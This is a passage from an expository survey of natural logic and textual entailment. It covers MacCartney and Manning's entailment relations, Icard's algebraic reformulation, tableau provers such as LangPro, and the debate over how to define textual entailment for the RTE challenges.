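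For replacements, much of the information needed in step 2 comes from a resource such as WordNet. Synonyms are equivalent, and a word forward-entails a more general one. Nouns for unrelated kinds of thing usually exclude each other (nothing is both a battle and a piece of chalk), whereas unrelated adjectives such as "weak" and "temporary" are usually independent. MacCartney puts the place names "Kyoto" and "Japan" in alternation, because if "Kyoto" forward-entailed "Japan", then "Kyoto is a beautiful city" would entail "Japan is a beautiful city". He still has "in Kyoto" entail "in Japan".

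Deleting a modifier normally gives forward entailment, as when "red car" becomes "car", and inserting one gives reverse entailment. Inserting or deleting "not" gives negation instead. Deleting "former" gives alternation, since a former student is not a student, and deleting "alleged" gives independence, since an alleged spy may or may not be a spy.

Some of these choices are deliberately loose. MacCartney treats "did sleep" and "has slept" as equivalent, partly because the official rules of the RTE challenges said to ignore tense. Numbers are harder to classify. If "four" means "at least four", then "I have four children" entails "I have two children", but if it means "exactly four", the two sentences exclude each other.

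### Projection

The up and down marks of the monotonicity calculus already settle what happens to forward and reverse entailment. The other relations need rules of their own, and the rules differ from one quantifier to another. Equivalence and independence pass through "not" and the common quantifiers unchanged. For the rest, MacCartney and Manning give these results:

| Relation between the words | Under "not" | Either position of "some" | Either position of "no" | Noun of "every" | Predicate of "every" |
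|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward entailment | reverse | forward | reverse | reverse | forward |
| reverse entailment | forward | reverse | forward | forward | reverse |
| negation | negation | cover | alternation | alternation | alternation |
| alternation | cover | independence | independence | independence | alternation |
| cover | alternation | cover | alternation | alternation | independence |

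"Early" and "late" exclude each other. So do "Everyone was early" and "Everyone was late", but "Someone was early" and "Someone was late" can both be true. "Every" therefore preserves alternation in its predicate, but "some" does not. When a word sits inside several such expressions, one applies the rules from the innermost expression outwards.

Several entries depend on the non-emptiness assumption. If nobody was there, "Everyone was early" and "Everyone was late" would both hold.

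Verbs are less regular. Most of them do not preserve exclusion. Nothing is both a cat and a dog, for example, but someone can eat both cats and dogs. A verb phrase such as "is married to" does preserve exclusion, because it normally allows only one object at a time. Being married to a German excludes being married to an Italian, at least where the law allows only one spouse. So the right projection can depend on knowledge of the world as well as on grammar.

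### Join

If we know the relation of x to y and that of y to z, we can sometimes determine the relation of x to z, called the join of the two. For example, "fish" and "human" are in alternation, and "human" and "nonhuman" are in negation, so every fish is nonhuman and the join is forward entailment. The table gives the joins of the five most important relations, with the relation of x to y on the left and that of y to z along the top. A dash means that more than one relation is possible.

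| | forward | reverse | negation | alternation | cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | forward | – | alternation | alternation | – |
| reverse | – | reverse | cover | – | cover |
| negation | cover | alternation | equivalence | reverse | forward |
| alternation | – | alternation | forward | – | forward |
| cover | cover | – | reverse | reverse | – |

Joining any relation with equivalence leaves that relation unchanged. Joining independence with negation gives independence, but joining independence with any other relation except equivalence leaves several possible relations. Of the 49 possible joins, 32 produce a single relation and 17 do not.

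If x and y are in alternation, and so are y and z, joining the two relations does not determine a single relation between x and z. MacCartney gives examples in which x and z are equivalent (gasoline, water, petrol), in forward entailment (pistol, knife, gun), in reverse entailment (dog, cat, terrier) and in alternation (rose, orchid, daisy). They can also be independent, as with woman, frog and doctor. All that follows is that x and z together do not cover the universe, since both exclude y.

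A computer can work out the whole table by brute force. Three sets x, y and z divide the universe into eight regions, each empty or not, which makes 256 patterns. For each join, the computer keeps the patterns that have the given relations between x and y and between y and z, then finds the relation between x and z in each. When both given relations are alternation, seven patterns remain, and they contain the five relations just listed. Independence is possible in all 17 unsettled joins, so the NatLog program records independence for them.

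### From "cat" to "not a poodle"

Three edits are enough for the inference from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle":

| Edit | Sentence | Relation between words | After projection | Relation to the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Stimpy is a cat | | | |
| replace "cat" with "dog" | Stimpy is a dog | alternation | alternation | alternation |
| insert "not" | Stimpy is not a dog | negation | negation | forward entailment |
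| replace "dog" with "poodle" | Stimpy is not a poodle | reverse | forward (under "not") | forward entailment |

The second step yields an entailment by joining alternation with negation, since being a cat excludes being a dog. The third step uses ordinary monotonicity. The intermediate sentence "Stimpy is a dog" is false whenever the premise is true, but this does not invalidate the inference, because the method tracks relations between sentences without asserting the sentences themselves.

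### Manage to, refuse to, admit that

Some verbs imply that the clause after them is true or false. If Ed managed to leave, he left, and if he refused to leave, he did not. Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen, in *Computing relative polarity for textual inference*, describe each such verb by a *signature*, which records what the verb implies about the clause when it is affirmed and when it is negated. They had to compile the list by hand. They classified 400 of the roughly 1,250 relevant verbs in their lexicon on a first pass, and about a third of those 400 carried some implication.

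MacCartney and Manning fit these signatures into their system by working out which relation results from deleting the verb. The table shows whether the sentence implies that the clause after the verb is true or false, with a dash where it implies neither.

| Verb | Affirmed | Negated | Deleting the verb gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| manage to | true | false | equivalence |
| force to | true | – | forward entailment |
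| permit to | – | false | reverse entailment |
| fail to | false | true | negation |
| refuse to | false | – | alternation |
| hesitate to | – | true | cover |
| believe that | – | – | independence |
| admit that | true | true | no relation fits |
| pretend that | false | false | no relation fits |

The first six rows are *implicative* verbs, and they match the six informative relations one for one. "Refuse to" gives alternation because "He refused to fight" and "He fought" cannot both be true but can both be false, since he may never have been asked. "Hesitate to" gives cover because "He hesitated to ask" and "He asked" can both be true but cannot both be false.

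These verbs can occur inside one another. "Ed did not forget to force Dave to leave" implies that Dave left, because "not" and "forget to" cancel out and "force to" then applies in an affirmative setting. Putting one verb inside another can also allow a conclusion that the inner verb alone does not. "Ed attempted to leave" doesn't tell us whether he left, but "Ed refused to attempt to leave" implies that he did not. Nairn and colleagues already had a procedure for such cases, but it could not replace words with more general or more specific ones. The combined system can derive "John didn't tango" from "John refused to dance", using the same sequence of relations as in the poodle example.

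MacCartney and Manning's next example compares "We were not permitted to smoke" with "We smoked Cuban cigars":

| Edit | Sentence | Relation between words | After projection | Relation to the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | We were not permitted to smoke | | | |
| delete "permitted to" | We did not smoke | reverse | forward (under "not") | forward entailment |
| delete "not" | We smoked | negation | negation | alternation |
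| insert "Cuban cigars" | We smoked Cuban cigars | reverse | reverse | alternation |

The result is that the two sentences contradict each other. Every step follows the rules, but the entry for "permit to" is doubtful. "We were not permitted to smoke, but we smoked anyway" is coherent, so by Winter's test the premise only makes it likely that nobody smoked. "Be able to" has the same signature and passes the test, since nobody can smoke without being able to. With "able" in place of "permitted", the same three edits establish a real contradiction. The calculus can therefore make a likely inference look valid if someone enters it in the list of word facts.

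"Ed did not refuse to participate" may lead a listener to conclude that Ed participated, but the speaker can go on to say that he was not even eligible. So Nairn and colleagues treated the conclusion as an *implicature*, which a speaker suggests without asserting and can take back without contradiction, and left it out of the signature.

### Why presuppositions do not fit

"He admitted that he knew" and "He didn't admit that he knew" both take it for granted that he knew. Such a *presupposition* still holds when the sentence is negated. Verbs that presuppose the truth of the clause after them, such as "admit that", are called *factive*. What a sentence implies depends on the construction as well as the verb. "Ed forgot to close the door" implies that he didn't close it, while "Ed forgot that the door was closed" implies that it was closed.

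"He didn't know" and "He didn't admit that he knew" cannot both be true, because the second presupposes that he did know. The correct relation between them is alternation. Projection gives the wrong relation if deleting "admit that" is treated as forward entailment, on the grounds that admitting that one knew implies having known. "Not" turns forward entailment into reverse entailment, so "He didn't know" would incorrectly entail "He didn't admit that he knew".

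No other choice of relation would solve the problem. If a sentence and its negation both entail p, then p is true in every situation, because one of the two is always true. But "He knew" could have been false, and the system excludes sentences that are true in every situation. An account of presupposition therefore needs more than inclusion between sets of situations. NatLog still treats "admit that" as forward entailment, because MacCartney found that this gave the right answer more often than not.

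### Where the method loses information

The procedure does not specify how to find the edits, and a poor choice can leave the relation between two sentences undetermined. "Rex is a dog" and "Rex is a bird" exclude each other, and replacing "dog" directly with "bird" gives the correct relation, alternation. Replacing "dog" with "cat" and then "cat" with "bird" gives two alternations, whose join does not determine how the first and last sentences are related.

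Even when every edit is necessary, their order can determine whether the result is useful. MacCartney derives "James Dean didn't dance without pants" from "Jimmy Dean refused to move without blue jeans" in seven edits. Two of the orders he tries give forward entailment. A third inserts "not" before deleting "refused to", producing "refused not to move". The insertion and the deletion each give alternation, and after the next edit all seven relations are possible, which is useless but not false. MacCartney reports that the order of edits very commonly makes no difference in real inference problems. For example, all six orders work for getting from "The doctor didn't hesitate to recommend Prozac" to "The doctor recommended medication".

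Long chains are risky for the same reason. When MacCartney and Manning joined randomly chosen relations, all seven relations became possible after about five joins on average, and no further join can narrow them down after that. Real edits are not random, and the risk comes mainly from mixing exclusion with other relations. Twenty deletions of ordinary modifiers in upward positions, for example, are twenty forward entailments, and their join is still forward entailment.

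The method also starts from a single premise, so it has no general way to combine "If it rains, the match is off" with "It is raining". One can sometimes encode a second premise as a relation between words. For example, recording a forward entailment from "man" to "mortal" replaces the premise "All men are mortal", so "Socrates is mortal" follows from "Socrates is a man". This works for premises that state a relation between two terms but fails for most others.

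A more surprising failure involves a textbook equivalence, one of de Morgan's laws for quantifiers. "Not all birds fly" and "Some birds do not fly" mean the same thing. The edits go like this:

1. Deleting the first "not" gives "All birds fly", in negation to the premise.
2. Replacing "all" with "some" gives "Some birds fly". This edit is forward entailment, and negation joined with forward entailment is cover.
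3. Inserting "not" gives "Some birds do not fly". In the predicate of "some", negation projects to cover, and cover joined with cover is unsettled.

The five remaining possibilities are equivalence (the correct answer), entailment in either direction, cover and independence. The other five orders give the same result. Counting the change from "all" to "some ... not" as a single edit that produces negation would give the correct answer, but MacCartney rejects this as ad hoc.

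So the method is incomplete. MacCartney also offers no formal proof that it is sound, meaning that its informative answers are always correct. He argues that looking for one would misunderstand the project, because the answers depend on judgements that resist formalisation, such as whether "three" entails "several" or "bank" entails "building". A reviewer invented an adverb, "X-ly", that adds nothing to the meaning of a verb but reverses monotonicity. From "John runs X-ly" to "John moves", the method gives forward entailment if the adverb is deleted first and reverse entailment if the verb is replaced first, so at least one answer must be wrong.

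MacCartney replies that no known word behaves like this, but in fact no word could. If adding "X-ly" never changes what a verb phrase means, then "runs X-ly" is more specific than "moves X-ly", just as "runs" is more specific than "moves", so the adverb preserves their order of specificity. The method gives incompatible answers because the example starts from two incompatible assumptions.

### Icard's algebraic version

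Icard (2012), in *Inclusion and Exclusion in Natural Language*, rebuilt the system so that it does have a soundness proof. He began by loosening the relations. For MacCartney and Manning, alternation means that two terms never overlap and together don't cover everything. Icard requires only that they never overlap, so negation becomes a special case of alternation. Forward entailment likewise includes equivalence, and his version of independence holds between any two terms, to record that nothing more is known about how they relate.

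Icard's definitions fix some small inaccuracies in the original tables. For example, "French" is strictly more specific than "European", but "French and Parisian" is equivalent to "European and Parisian". The original table gives strict forward entailment for the second pair, which is wrong. Forward entailment as Icard defines it is correct here, though less informative than equivalence.

He then replaced the separate projection rules for each word with general properties of functions. Besides being upward or downward monotone, a function f may have one of these properties:

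| Property | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| additive | f(x or y) = f(x) or f(y) | Some bird sings or swims = some bird sings or some bird swims |
| multiplicative | f(x and y) = f(x) and f(y) | Every bird sings and swims = every bird sings and every bird swims |
| anti-additive | f(x or y) = f(x) and f(y) | No bird sings or swims = no bird sings and no bird swims |
| anti-multiplicative | f(x and y) = f(x) or f(y) | Not every bird sings and swims = not every bird sings or not every bird swims |

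"Not" is both anti-additive and anti-multiplicative, and "is" is both additive and multiplicative. These two combinations, the four properties on their own, plain upward, plain downward and no known property make nine signatures. The projections follow by algebra. For example, suppose x and y have no members in common and f is multiplicative. Then the conjunction of f(x) and f(y) is equivalent to f(x and y), which is f of the empty set. If f is "every bird ...", this means that every bird belongs to the empty set, which is false if there are birds, so f(x) and f(y) exclude each other. Only this last step requires existential import, which Icard treats as a choice about the meaning of "every" that the calculus does not require.

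The properties also distinguish words with the same monotonicity. "Some" and "at least two" are both upward monotone in both positions, but only "some" is additive. If there are any birds, some bird sings or some bird doesn't, so "some" maps negation to cover. "At least two" does not, because if there are only two birds and one sings, "at least two birds sing" and "at least two birds don't sing" are both false.

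In one example, Icard infers "Not every job that involves a cephalopod is safe" from "Every job that involves a giant squid is dangerous." Replacing "dangerous" with "safe" gives alternation. Replacing "giant squid" with "cephalopod" in the noun position of "every" gives reverse entailment, and alternation joined with reverse entailment is still alternation. Replacing "every" with "not every" gives negation, and alternation joined with negation is forward entailment.

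As with "cat" and "non-poodle", any exclusion can be rewritten as an inclusion. Icard acknowledges this and sees the real gain in the new signatures. Grammar offers independent evidence for them. "Any" and "ever" usually need only a downward position, but the linguist Frans Zwarts found expressions that need more. "No scholar has written about it in years" is fine, while "Few scholars have written about it in years" is not, because "no" is anti-additive and "few" is only downward. "A tad bit" seems to need a context that is also anti-multiplicative, which "not" provides and "no customer" does not.

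Icard's theorem guarantees that whatever the calculus derives is true if the word relations and signatures supplied to it are true. It doesn't establish that those inputs are true, so MacCartney's worries about "bank" and "several" remain. The calculus is also incomplete. A poorly chosen intermediate step still loses information, so one can get from "some squid" to "some cephalopod" directly, but not by way of "some octopus". The calculus also can't derive De Morgan's laws, or "No job is dangerous" from "Every job is safe". The signatures record how "every" and "no" each behave, but that last inference relies on a particular connection between the two, which other pairs of quantifiers with the same signatures lack.

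### Tableau provers

A different response is to search for a counterexample instead of editing one sentence into another. The program builds a tree called a *tableau*. It assumes that the premises are true and the hypothesis false, then breaks these assumptions into simpler ones, adding a branch for each alternative. A branch closes when it contains a contradiction. If every branch closes, no counterexample exists and the hypothesis follows. Muskens (2010), in *An Analytic Tableau System for Natural Logic*, designed such a system for formulas that stay close to the wording of the sentence, with rules based on monotonicity and the other properties in Icard's list.

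Muskens has a rule for pairs like "some" and "every" that makes De Morgan's law almost trivial to prove. Under this rule, if "some A is not B" is false, then "every A is B" is true. To test whether "Not every bird flies" entails "Some bird does not fly", assume the first is true and the second false. The first assumption makes "Every bird flies" false, while the second makes it true by the rule. This contradiction closes the only branch, so the entailment holds.

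Several premises cause no difficulty either, because they all go in at the top of the tree. *LangPro* describes a program built on Muskens's system and shows it proving that "Several pugs bark" and "Every dog which barks is vicious" together contradict "No pug is evil". The program assumes that all three are true:

1. Some individual, call it c, is a pug and barks (from the first sentence).
2. c is not evil (from the third sentence, since c is a pug).
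3. Either c is not a dog which barks, or c is vicious (from the second sentence).
4. The first alternative fails, because pugs are dogs and c barks.
5. The second alternative fails, because the program's word list links "vicious" to "evil".

Both branches close, so the three sentences cannot all be true.

Introducing an individual like c brings the method closer to first-order logic, and some of the old problems return. Muskens warns that complete rules for "every" and "some" will make the system undecidable. He suggests that people may rely on rules that take less computation, and that only experiments can show which ones. LangPro has about 80 rules, a quarter of them from Muskens and the rest collected by hand from development examples. By default it stops after 400 rule applications, so a proof may exist even when LangPro doesn't find one.

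For each problem, it builds one tableau to test for entailment and another to test for contradiction. It answers "neutral" if neither tableau closes or if both do. A self-contradictory premise strictly entails everything, so both tableaux close and the answer is "neutral", which an ordinary reader might prefer.

*Learning as Abduction* (2020) uses LangPro to build a prover that learns from data. It contrasts LangPro with systems that first translate sentences into a meaning representation and then run a proof engine on it. In LangPro, these two steps are hard to separate. LangPro's proofs can also be read step by step, and *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) proposes using them as explanations that other systems should learn to produce. The paper lists LangPro as one of only two logic-based systems to reach the human level of about 84% accuracy on SICK. LangPro's precision is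 94%, compared with 84% for the other system.

Some of the remaining errors have little to do with the logic. LangPro does not work out which sense of a word a sentence uses. Unless a user restricts the number of senses, it accepts an entailment between two words if WordNet links any sense of one to any sense of the other. An optional setting lets it split phrases such as "baby kangaroo" into two claims, so that a baby kangaroo is both a kangaroo and a baby, which *LangPro* describes as "for better or worse".

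## Textual entailment: what a typical reader would infer

Textual entailment starts from what people conclude when they read, whereas every system described so far derives a hypothesis from the words and structure of the premise. For the first PASCAL challenge, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini said that a text T entails a hypothesis H if people who understand T in the usual way can infer H from it. In the slightly different wording that became standard, T entails H when a human reading T would typically infer that H is most likely true. Garoufi (2007), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Applied Textual Entailment*, traces this wording to a 2004 paper by Dagan and Glickman. Dagan, Dolan and colleagues (2009), in *Recognizing textual entailment*, define it more briefly as whether a reader can "plausibly" infer one text from another.

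Garoufi gives an example from the second challenge. The text is "If destruction of the rainforest continues, global warming will continue to take place", and the hypothesis is "Destruction of the rainforest affects the world's weather". The text doesn't mention weather, and it doesn't strictly state that the destruction causes the warming. Most readers assume, without noticing, that the destruction causes warming and that warming affects the weather.

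Glickman, Dagan and Koppel also worked with a probabilistic version, in which T entails H if learning T raises the probability that H is true:

P(H | T) > P(H)

This definition accepts some hypotheses that a typical reader would not infer and excludes some that the reader would accept. "Ann bought a lottery ticket" slightly raises the probability of "Ann won the lottery", which satisfies the inequality, but no reader would infer that Ann won. A reader of any text will think it most likely true that Paris is in France, but the inequality excludes that hypothesis if the text has no bearing on it. It also excludes mathematical theorems, which every premise entails on the strict definition, because their probability is already 1 and cannot rise. A usable definition seems to require both that H is probable given T and that T is relevant to H.

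### What the annotators were told

The guidelines for the first challenge required annotators to answer False if any part of the hypothesis went beyond what they could infer from the text, but very probable inferences counted as True. The organisers' example paired a text about a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal with the hypothesis that the cardinal died in 1993. They conceded that he could have been wounded in the shootout and died of his wounds in 1994, but they labelled the pair True.

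Annotators also had to avoid vague examples, where the hypothesis had some chance of being true, but not clearly a very high one. A second annotator then judged each pair without seeing where it came from. The organisers discarded the pairs on which the two annotators disagreed and others that looked controversial, which together made up about a third of the original collection. The definition relies on what a typical reader would infer, but the finished test set contains few cases where that is hard to determine.

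Glickman's later guidelines, which Garoufi lists, add that annotators may assume whatever a typical reader of that type of text knows, but not highly specific knowledge.

### What should the test contain?

Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch, linguists at the Palo Alto Research Center, welcomed the challenge but thought its organisers had defined its boundaries badly. In *Local Textual Inference* (2005), they start from what an author is responsible for having conveyed. A reader can't tell from the sentence "The earth is flat" alone that it is false, so they assume the author is trustworthy and ask what the wording commits the author to. They find three kinds of commitment and add a small amount of shared knowledge.

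| Source of the inference | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night | Tony Hall was in Baghdad on Sunday night |
| conventional implicature | Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right | Bush was right |
| conversational implicature | Some soldiers were killed | Not all soldiers were killed |
| shared knowledge | Tony Hall was in Baghdad | Tony Hall was in Iraq |

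Entailments follow from what the author asserts and what the words mean. They include the substitutions of the monotonicity calculus and inferences from an event to one of its parts. For example, "Bill murdered John" entails "John died".

A *conventional implicature* is a commitment that comes with a particular word or construction but is not the main point of the sentence. Zaenen and colleagues use the term to cover presuppositions as well. Newspapers rely on conventional implicatures for background, as in "Hanssen, who sold FBI secrets to the Russians, could face the death penalty". A small change in wording can remove the commitment. "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" commits the author to Ames's success, but "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" does not. Karttunen and Zaenen argue in *Veridicity* that inserted remarks like the one about Hanssen are not always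 the author's own. If the sentence begins "The New York Times reported that", the remark might be the newspaper's.

A *conversational implicature* depends on the assumption that cooperative authors say as much as they know, and the author can cancel it. "I had the time to read your paper" suggests that I read it, but I can go on to say that I played tennis instead. Zaenen and colleagues would accept such inferences in a test that shows only one sentence, unless that sentence cancels them. They exclude implicatures that depend on a special setting. For example, a letter of recommendation that praises only the candidate's handwriting implies that the candidate is weak, but only to someone who knows that it is a letter of recommendation.

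They allow shared knowledge of calendars, measurement, basic geometry and fixed facts such as the location of Baghdad. They admit that the line between this knowledge and knowledge of language is unclear. For example, knowing that Tuesday follows Monday may be part of knowing English.

Several pairs that the organisers had labelled True fit none of these categories:

- "Hippos do come into conflict with people quite often" is supposed to entail "Hippopotamus attacks human". But "conflict" is the more general word, so the inference runs the wrong way.
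- "Green cards are becoming more difficult to obtain" is supposed to entail that they are now difficult to get. Something can become more difficult and still be easy.
- A statement said to be from al Qaida claimed that the group had kidnapped an American in Riyadh. The hypothesis presents the kidnapping as a fact.
- Female employees are suing Wal-Mart, claiming that it kept them out of management because they were women. The hypothesis is that Wal-Mart faces a suit for sexual discrimination, which Zaenen and colleagues think requires specialised legal knowledge.

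Some of these four labels are defensible under the organisers' own definition, although Zaenen and colleagues call all of them plain errors. Anyone who hears that hippos often come into conflict with people will probably assume that a hippo sometimes attacks someone. People seldom report that an easy thing has become slightly harder, so many readers would also conclude that green cards are hard to get. Most readers could make the Wal-Mart inference without legal training. The al Qaida label is harder to defend, because the hypothesis presents the claim as fact and also adds that the victim was working in Riyadh, which the text does not mention. Under the guidelines, such additions should be marked False.

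Another of their complaints holds whichever definition one prefers. The organisers had no consistent rule about how much a reader knows. One pair they labelled True requires the reader to know that BSE stands for "bovine spongiform encephalopathy", while one they labelled False requires the reader to know that people call the Nirvana song "Smells Like Teen Spirit" simply "Teen Spirit".

Zaenen and colleagues proposed adding invented pairs, each built to test one kind of inference. Many of the challenge's pairs came from different newspaper reports of the same event, often based on the same agency story, so they covered a narrow range of constructions. Garoufi supports this complaint with a count by Bayer and colleagues, who found that 94% of one development set consisted of paraphrases. Invented sentences are artificial, but Zaenen and colleagues reply that separating language from world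 knowledge is artificial too, and that nobody will solve the problem without dividing it into manageable pieces.

Christopher Manning, later the co-author of the system of seven relations, took the opposite side in 2006. By Garoufi's account, Manning shared the worry about whether the task was useful in practice but thought that restricting it would make the problem worse. People draw inferences from text all the time without sorting them into kinds. A test made of artificial sentences could reward programs that do well on those sentences but are of little use on real ones, which would also defeat the scientific purpose of the challenge. In a talk that year, *Robust Textual Inference*, Manning (2006) described the task as drawing conclusions from any piece of text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that takes. On this view, the hippo pair belongs in the test because ordinary readers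 accept it, even if a linguist cannot classify it.

Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied that a test should contain both natural and laboratory examples, since laboratory examples isolate a phenomenon that real text mixes with others. They pointed to a three-part labelling scheme from the AQUAINT research programme. *Polarity* is true, false or unknown. *Force* is plausible if more context could change the answer, and strict if it could not. *Source* is linguistic if a competent speaker who knew nothing else could give the answer, and world otherwise. "Tina can fly", given that Tina is a brown bird, would be labelled true, plausible and world, and so would the hippo pair. With these labels, a test can include such pairs, and anyone interested only in strict inferences can leave them out of the count.

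The source label, which separates linguistic from world knowledge, is the weak point. Garoufi finds this distinction crude and hard to apply, and the evidence suggests that the two are thoroughly mixed in real text. Vanderwende and colleagues judged by hand that a perfect analysis of syntax would settle 37% of the pairs in the first test set, and that adding a thesaurus would raise this to 49%. Clark and colleagues examined a quarter of the True pairs in the third challenge and found that the vast majority needed significant world knowledge, mostly ordinary facts that no dictionary definition contains. *Did It Happen?*, by de Marneffe, Manning and Potts, argues that whether a text presents an event as having happened also depends partly on context and world knowledge, and not only on verbs such as "claim" and "realize". The 2005 classification allows for only a little shared knowledge, so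 it would exclude much of what the challenge was testing. These findings do less damage to the distinction between strict and plausible inferences, because it can be drawn wherever the knowledge comes from.

### Definitions built from logic

Neither side of this dispute defined textual entailment precisely. In *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), Korman, Mack and colleagues seek a definition by the usual philosophical method of proposing one, looking for counterexamples and revising it. They try five logical definitions before turning to what a typical reader would infer.

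The simplest definition of entailment is *material implication*, the "if ... then" of elementary logic, which is false only when the text T is true and the hypothesis H is false. Under this definition, any text would entail any true hypothesis, so "Albany is the capital of New York" would entail "Austin is the capital of Texas".

*Strict implication*, another name for valid inference, handles the capitals example correctly, since Texas might have chosen another city. But it still gives the odd results noted earlier when a premise contradicts itself or a hypothesis cannot be false. For example, "Oswego is the capital of New York" would entail that El Paso either is or is not the capital of Texas.

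In both failures T has nothing to do with H, so one might require *relevant implication*, in which the derivation of H must use T. This excludes the hypothesis about El Paso, which one can derive without any premises, but it doesn't exclude difficult mathematics. Axioms relevantly imply any theorem with a proof that uses all of them, even if the proof is so long and ingenious that no human will ever find it.

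Under the fourth definition, T entails H if nobody could believe T without believing H. This excludes the theorem, since many people accept the axioms without having heard of it. But the definition is too demanding. "There are Algerians in Paris" should entail "There are Algerians in France", yet someone who thinks Paris is in Italy could believe the first without believing the second. The definition is also too generous when nobody can believe T. If nobody can believe that something is green and nothing is green, then nobody can believe it without believing that El Paso is the capital of Texas, so the definition makes the first entail the second.

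Combining the third and fourth attempts does not help. The Algerian example still fails, and Korman and colleagues construct a counterexample that satisfies both conditions. They add "something is green and nothing is green" to both the axioms in the text and the theorem in the hypothesis. The axioms still relevantly imply the theorem, and since nobody can believe the new text, nobody can believe it without believing the new hypothesis.

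The Algerian example counts against strict and relevant implication too, because Paris could in principle become part of another country. Adding "Paris is in France" as a second premise could fix this, and a logic-based program does so when it consults a list of geographical facts. Implicatures are harder to handle this way. Readers conclude from "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" that some passengers died, because the writer would otherwise have said that everyone survived. But the sentence would still be true if everyone had.

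### From "would infer" to "would be justified in inferring"

The definition in terms of a reader avoids all these counterexamples. Korman and colleagues take it as their new starting point and then make five repairs to it.

| Wording | Problem case | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| a reader of T would infer that H is most probably true | "Lions are dangerous" would entail "I am reading something right now" | the reader must infer H from T |
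| ... would infer from T ... | "All your base are belong to us" would entail that its author is not a native speaker of English | the reader must infer H from what T states, ignoring how it is worded |
| ... would infer from what T states ... | "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" would not entail that Charles has no ablutophobia (extreme fear of bathing) | "would be justified in inferring" |
| ... would be justified in inferring that H is most probably true | "John entered a million-ticket raffle" would entail "John lost the raffle" | drop "most probably" |
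| ... would be justified in inferring H | what follows depends on what the reader knows | specify a group of readers |

The bath example shows that readers do not draw every conclusion available to them. Most people have never heard of ablutophobia, so it never occurs to them that Charles does not have it. They would still be justified in inferring this, by which Korman and colleagues mean that the inference would be reasonable given what these readers know.

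The original 2005 wording, on which people "can" infer H from T, would cover the bath example, but it is too broad. A clever enough person can infer the difficult theorem from the axioms, and a confused one can infer from "Tom is from Paris" that Tom is from Italy.

Korman and colleagues mention a simpler repair in a footnote, which is to let the reader see both T and H and ask whether the reader would then infer H. Annotators already work this way. But this repair does not exclude common mistakes, as requiring the inference to be "justified" does. For example, most people given the premises of the syllogism *fesapo* accepted an invalid conclusion. That fallacy is a textual entailment if textual entailment is whatever a typical reader would infer, but not if the reader has to be justified. However, a definition that requires justification no longer describes something one can simply observe,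 because annotators can report what they infer but may be wrong about whether they are justified.

Inferring is also different from believing. "The moon is made of green cheese" entails "The moon is made of cheese", although no reader is justified in believing either. A pacifist who holds that killing is always wrong may infer that killing a dangerous tapeworm is wrong, and then give up the principle rather than accept that conclusion. So Korman and colleagues understand "infer" as reasoning from one proposition to another, which a person can do without accepting either.

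### The raffle

If John has one of the million tickets, the probability that he lost is 99.9999%. Korman and colleagues hold that the text still does not entail "John lost the raffle". They argue that someone wins and there is no good reason to think it isn't John, so a reader may infer that John probably lost, but not that he lost. Dropping "most probably" from the definition gives this result.

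The challenge's guidelines imply the opposite, because they tell annotators to mark very probable inferences True. The cardinal's death in 1993 is surely less certain than John's losing. If the revised definition is read as requiring certainty, it would exclude the cardinal example, along with "Tina can fly" and many pairs that datasets label as entailment.

But Korman and colleagues cannot be demanding certainty, because they accept inferences much less certain than the one about the raffle, such as the one about the passengers. In another example, from the first challenge, a text describing Yemen as an "Arab, Islamic, and independent sovereign state" entails that its national language is Arabic. They count this as a genuine textual entailment while pointing out that such a state might have no national language. No probability threshold would accept the inferences about Yemen and the passengers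 but reject the one about John.

The cases might differ in the kind of support that the text provides. If no passenger had died, one would want to know why the author wrote "most". If an Arab state had some other national language, there would be a reason for it. If Tina cannot fly, there is a reason for that too, such as her being a penguin, injured or very young. If John won the raffle, there is nothing to explain, since somebody had to win. On this reading, a text justifies inferring H outright when the text being true and H false would call for an explanation, and odds alone never create that need. This would preserve most of the likely inferences in the datasets. Korman and colleagues do not state this condition, however, and their definition depends entirely on the word "justified".

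Even the generous reading excludes some likely inferences. Suppose a box holds a thousand envelopes, 990 of them contain a coupon, and Ann takes one at random. An annotator who follows the "very probable" rule has to accept "Ann got a coupon", but the revised definition rejects it. This seems strange if the aim is to find texts that people can rely on, since the odds here may well be better than for Yemen's national language. The intuition about the raffle may also come partly from the word "lost", which sounds like a report of the draw.

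Under the probabilistic definition, the text entails "John lost the raffle" but not "John did not win the raffle". Before reading the text, one had little reason to think that John lost, because he might not have entered, and the text makes it far more probable that he did. But it was almost certain beforehand that he did not win, since people who don't enter don't win, and learning that he entered makes this very slightly less probable. Most readers would find it hard to accept one hypothesis and reject the other.

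Keeping "most likely" also has a drawback, because nobody has specified how likely that is. Cabrio and Magnini (2013), in *Decomposing Semantic Inferences*, note that there is no clear line between strong and weak inductive reasoning (reasoning that makes its conclusion probable) and that the line may shift with context. Still, the challenge's annotators worked with "most likely", so it better describes the data they produced. A future dataset could adopt the somewhat narrower relation that Korman and colleagues have defined, if its guidelines told annotators what to do with bare odds.

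### Chemists, long proofs and sarcasm

The last repair makes the definition relative to a group of readers. T textually entails H for group G if, typically, a member of G who reads T would be justified in inferring what H states from what T states. Chemists know that ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is FeSO₄·7H₂O, so for them a text saying that ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green entails that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green. For most other people it does not. Likewise, "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" for New Zealanders, who know where Tauranga is.

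Korman and colleagues defend the relative definition by considering who is searching, against the objection that each such pair has one correct label and some readers are merely ignorant. Someone who knows no chemistry and asks about FeSO₄·7H₂O gets no help from a page that uses only the other name. Glickman's guidelines had already mentioned the typical reader of a given type of text. Under the relative definition, either label for the BSE and Nirvana pairs could be right for some group, but the organisers had not chosen one group for both. For a program, choosing the group means choosing which background facts it may use.

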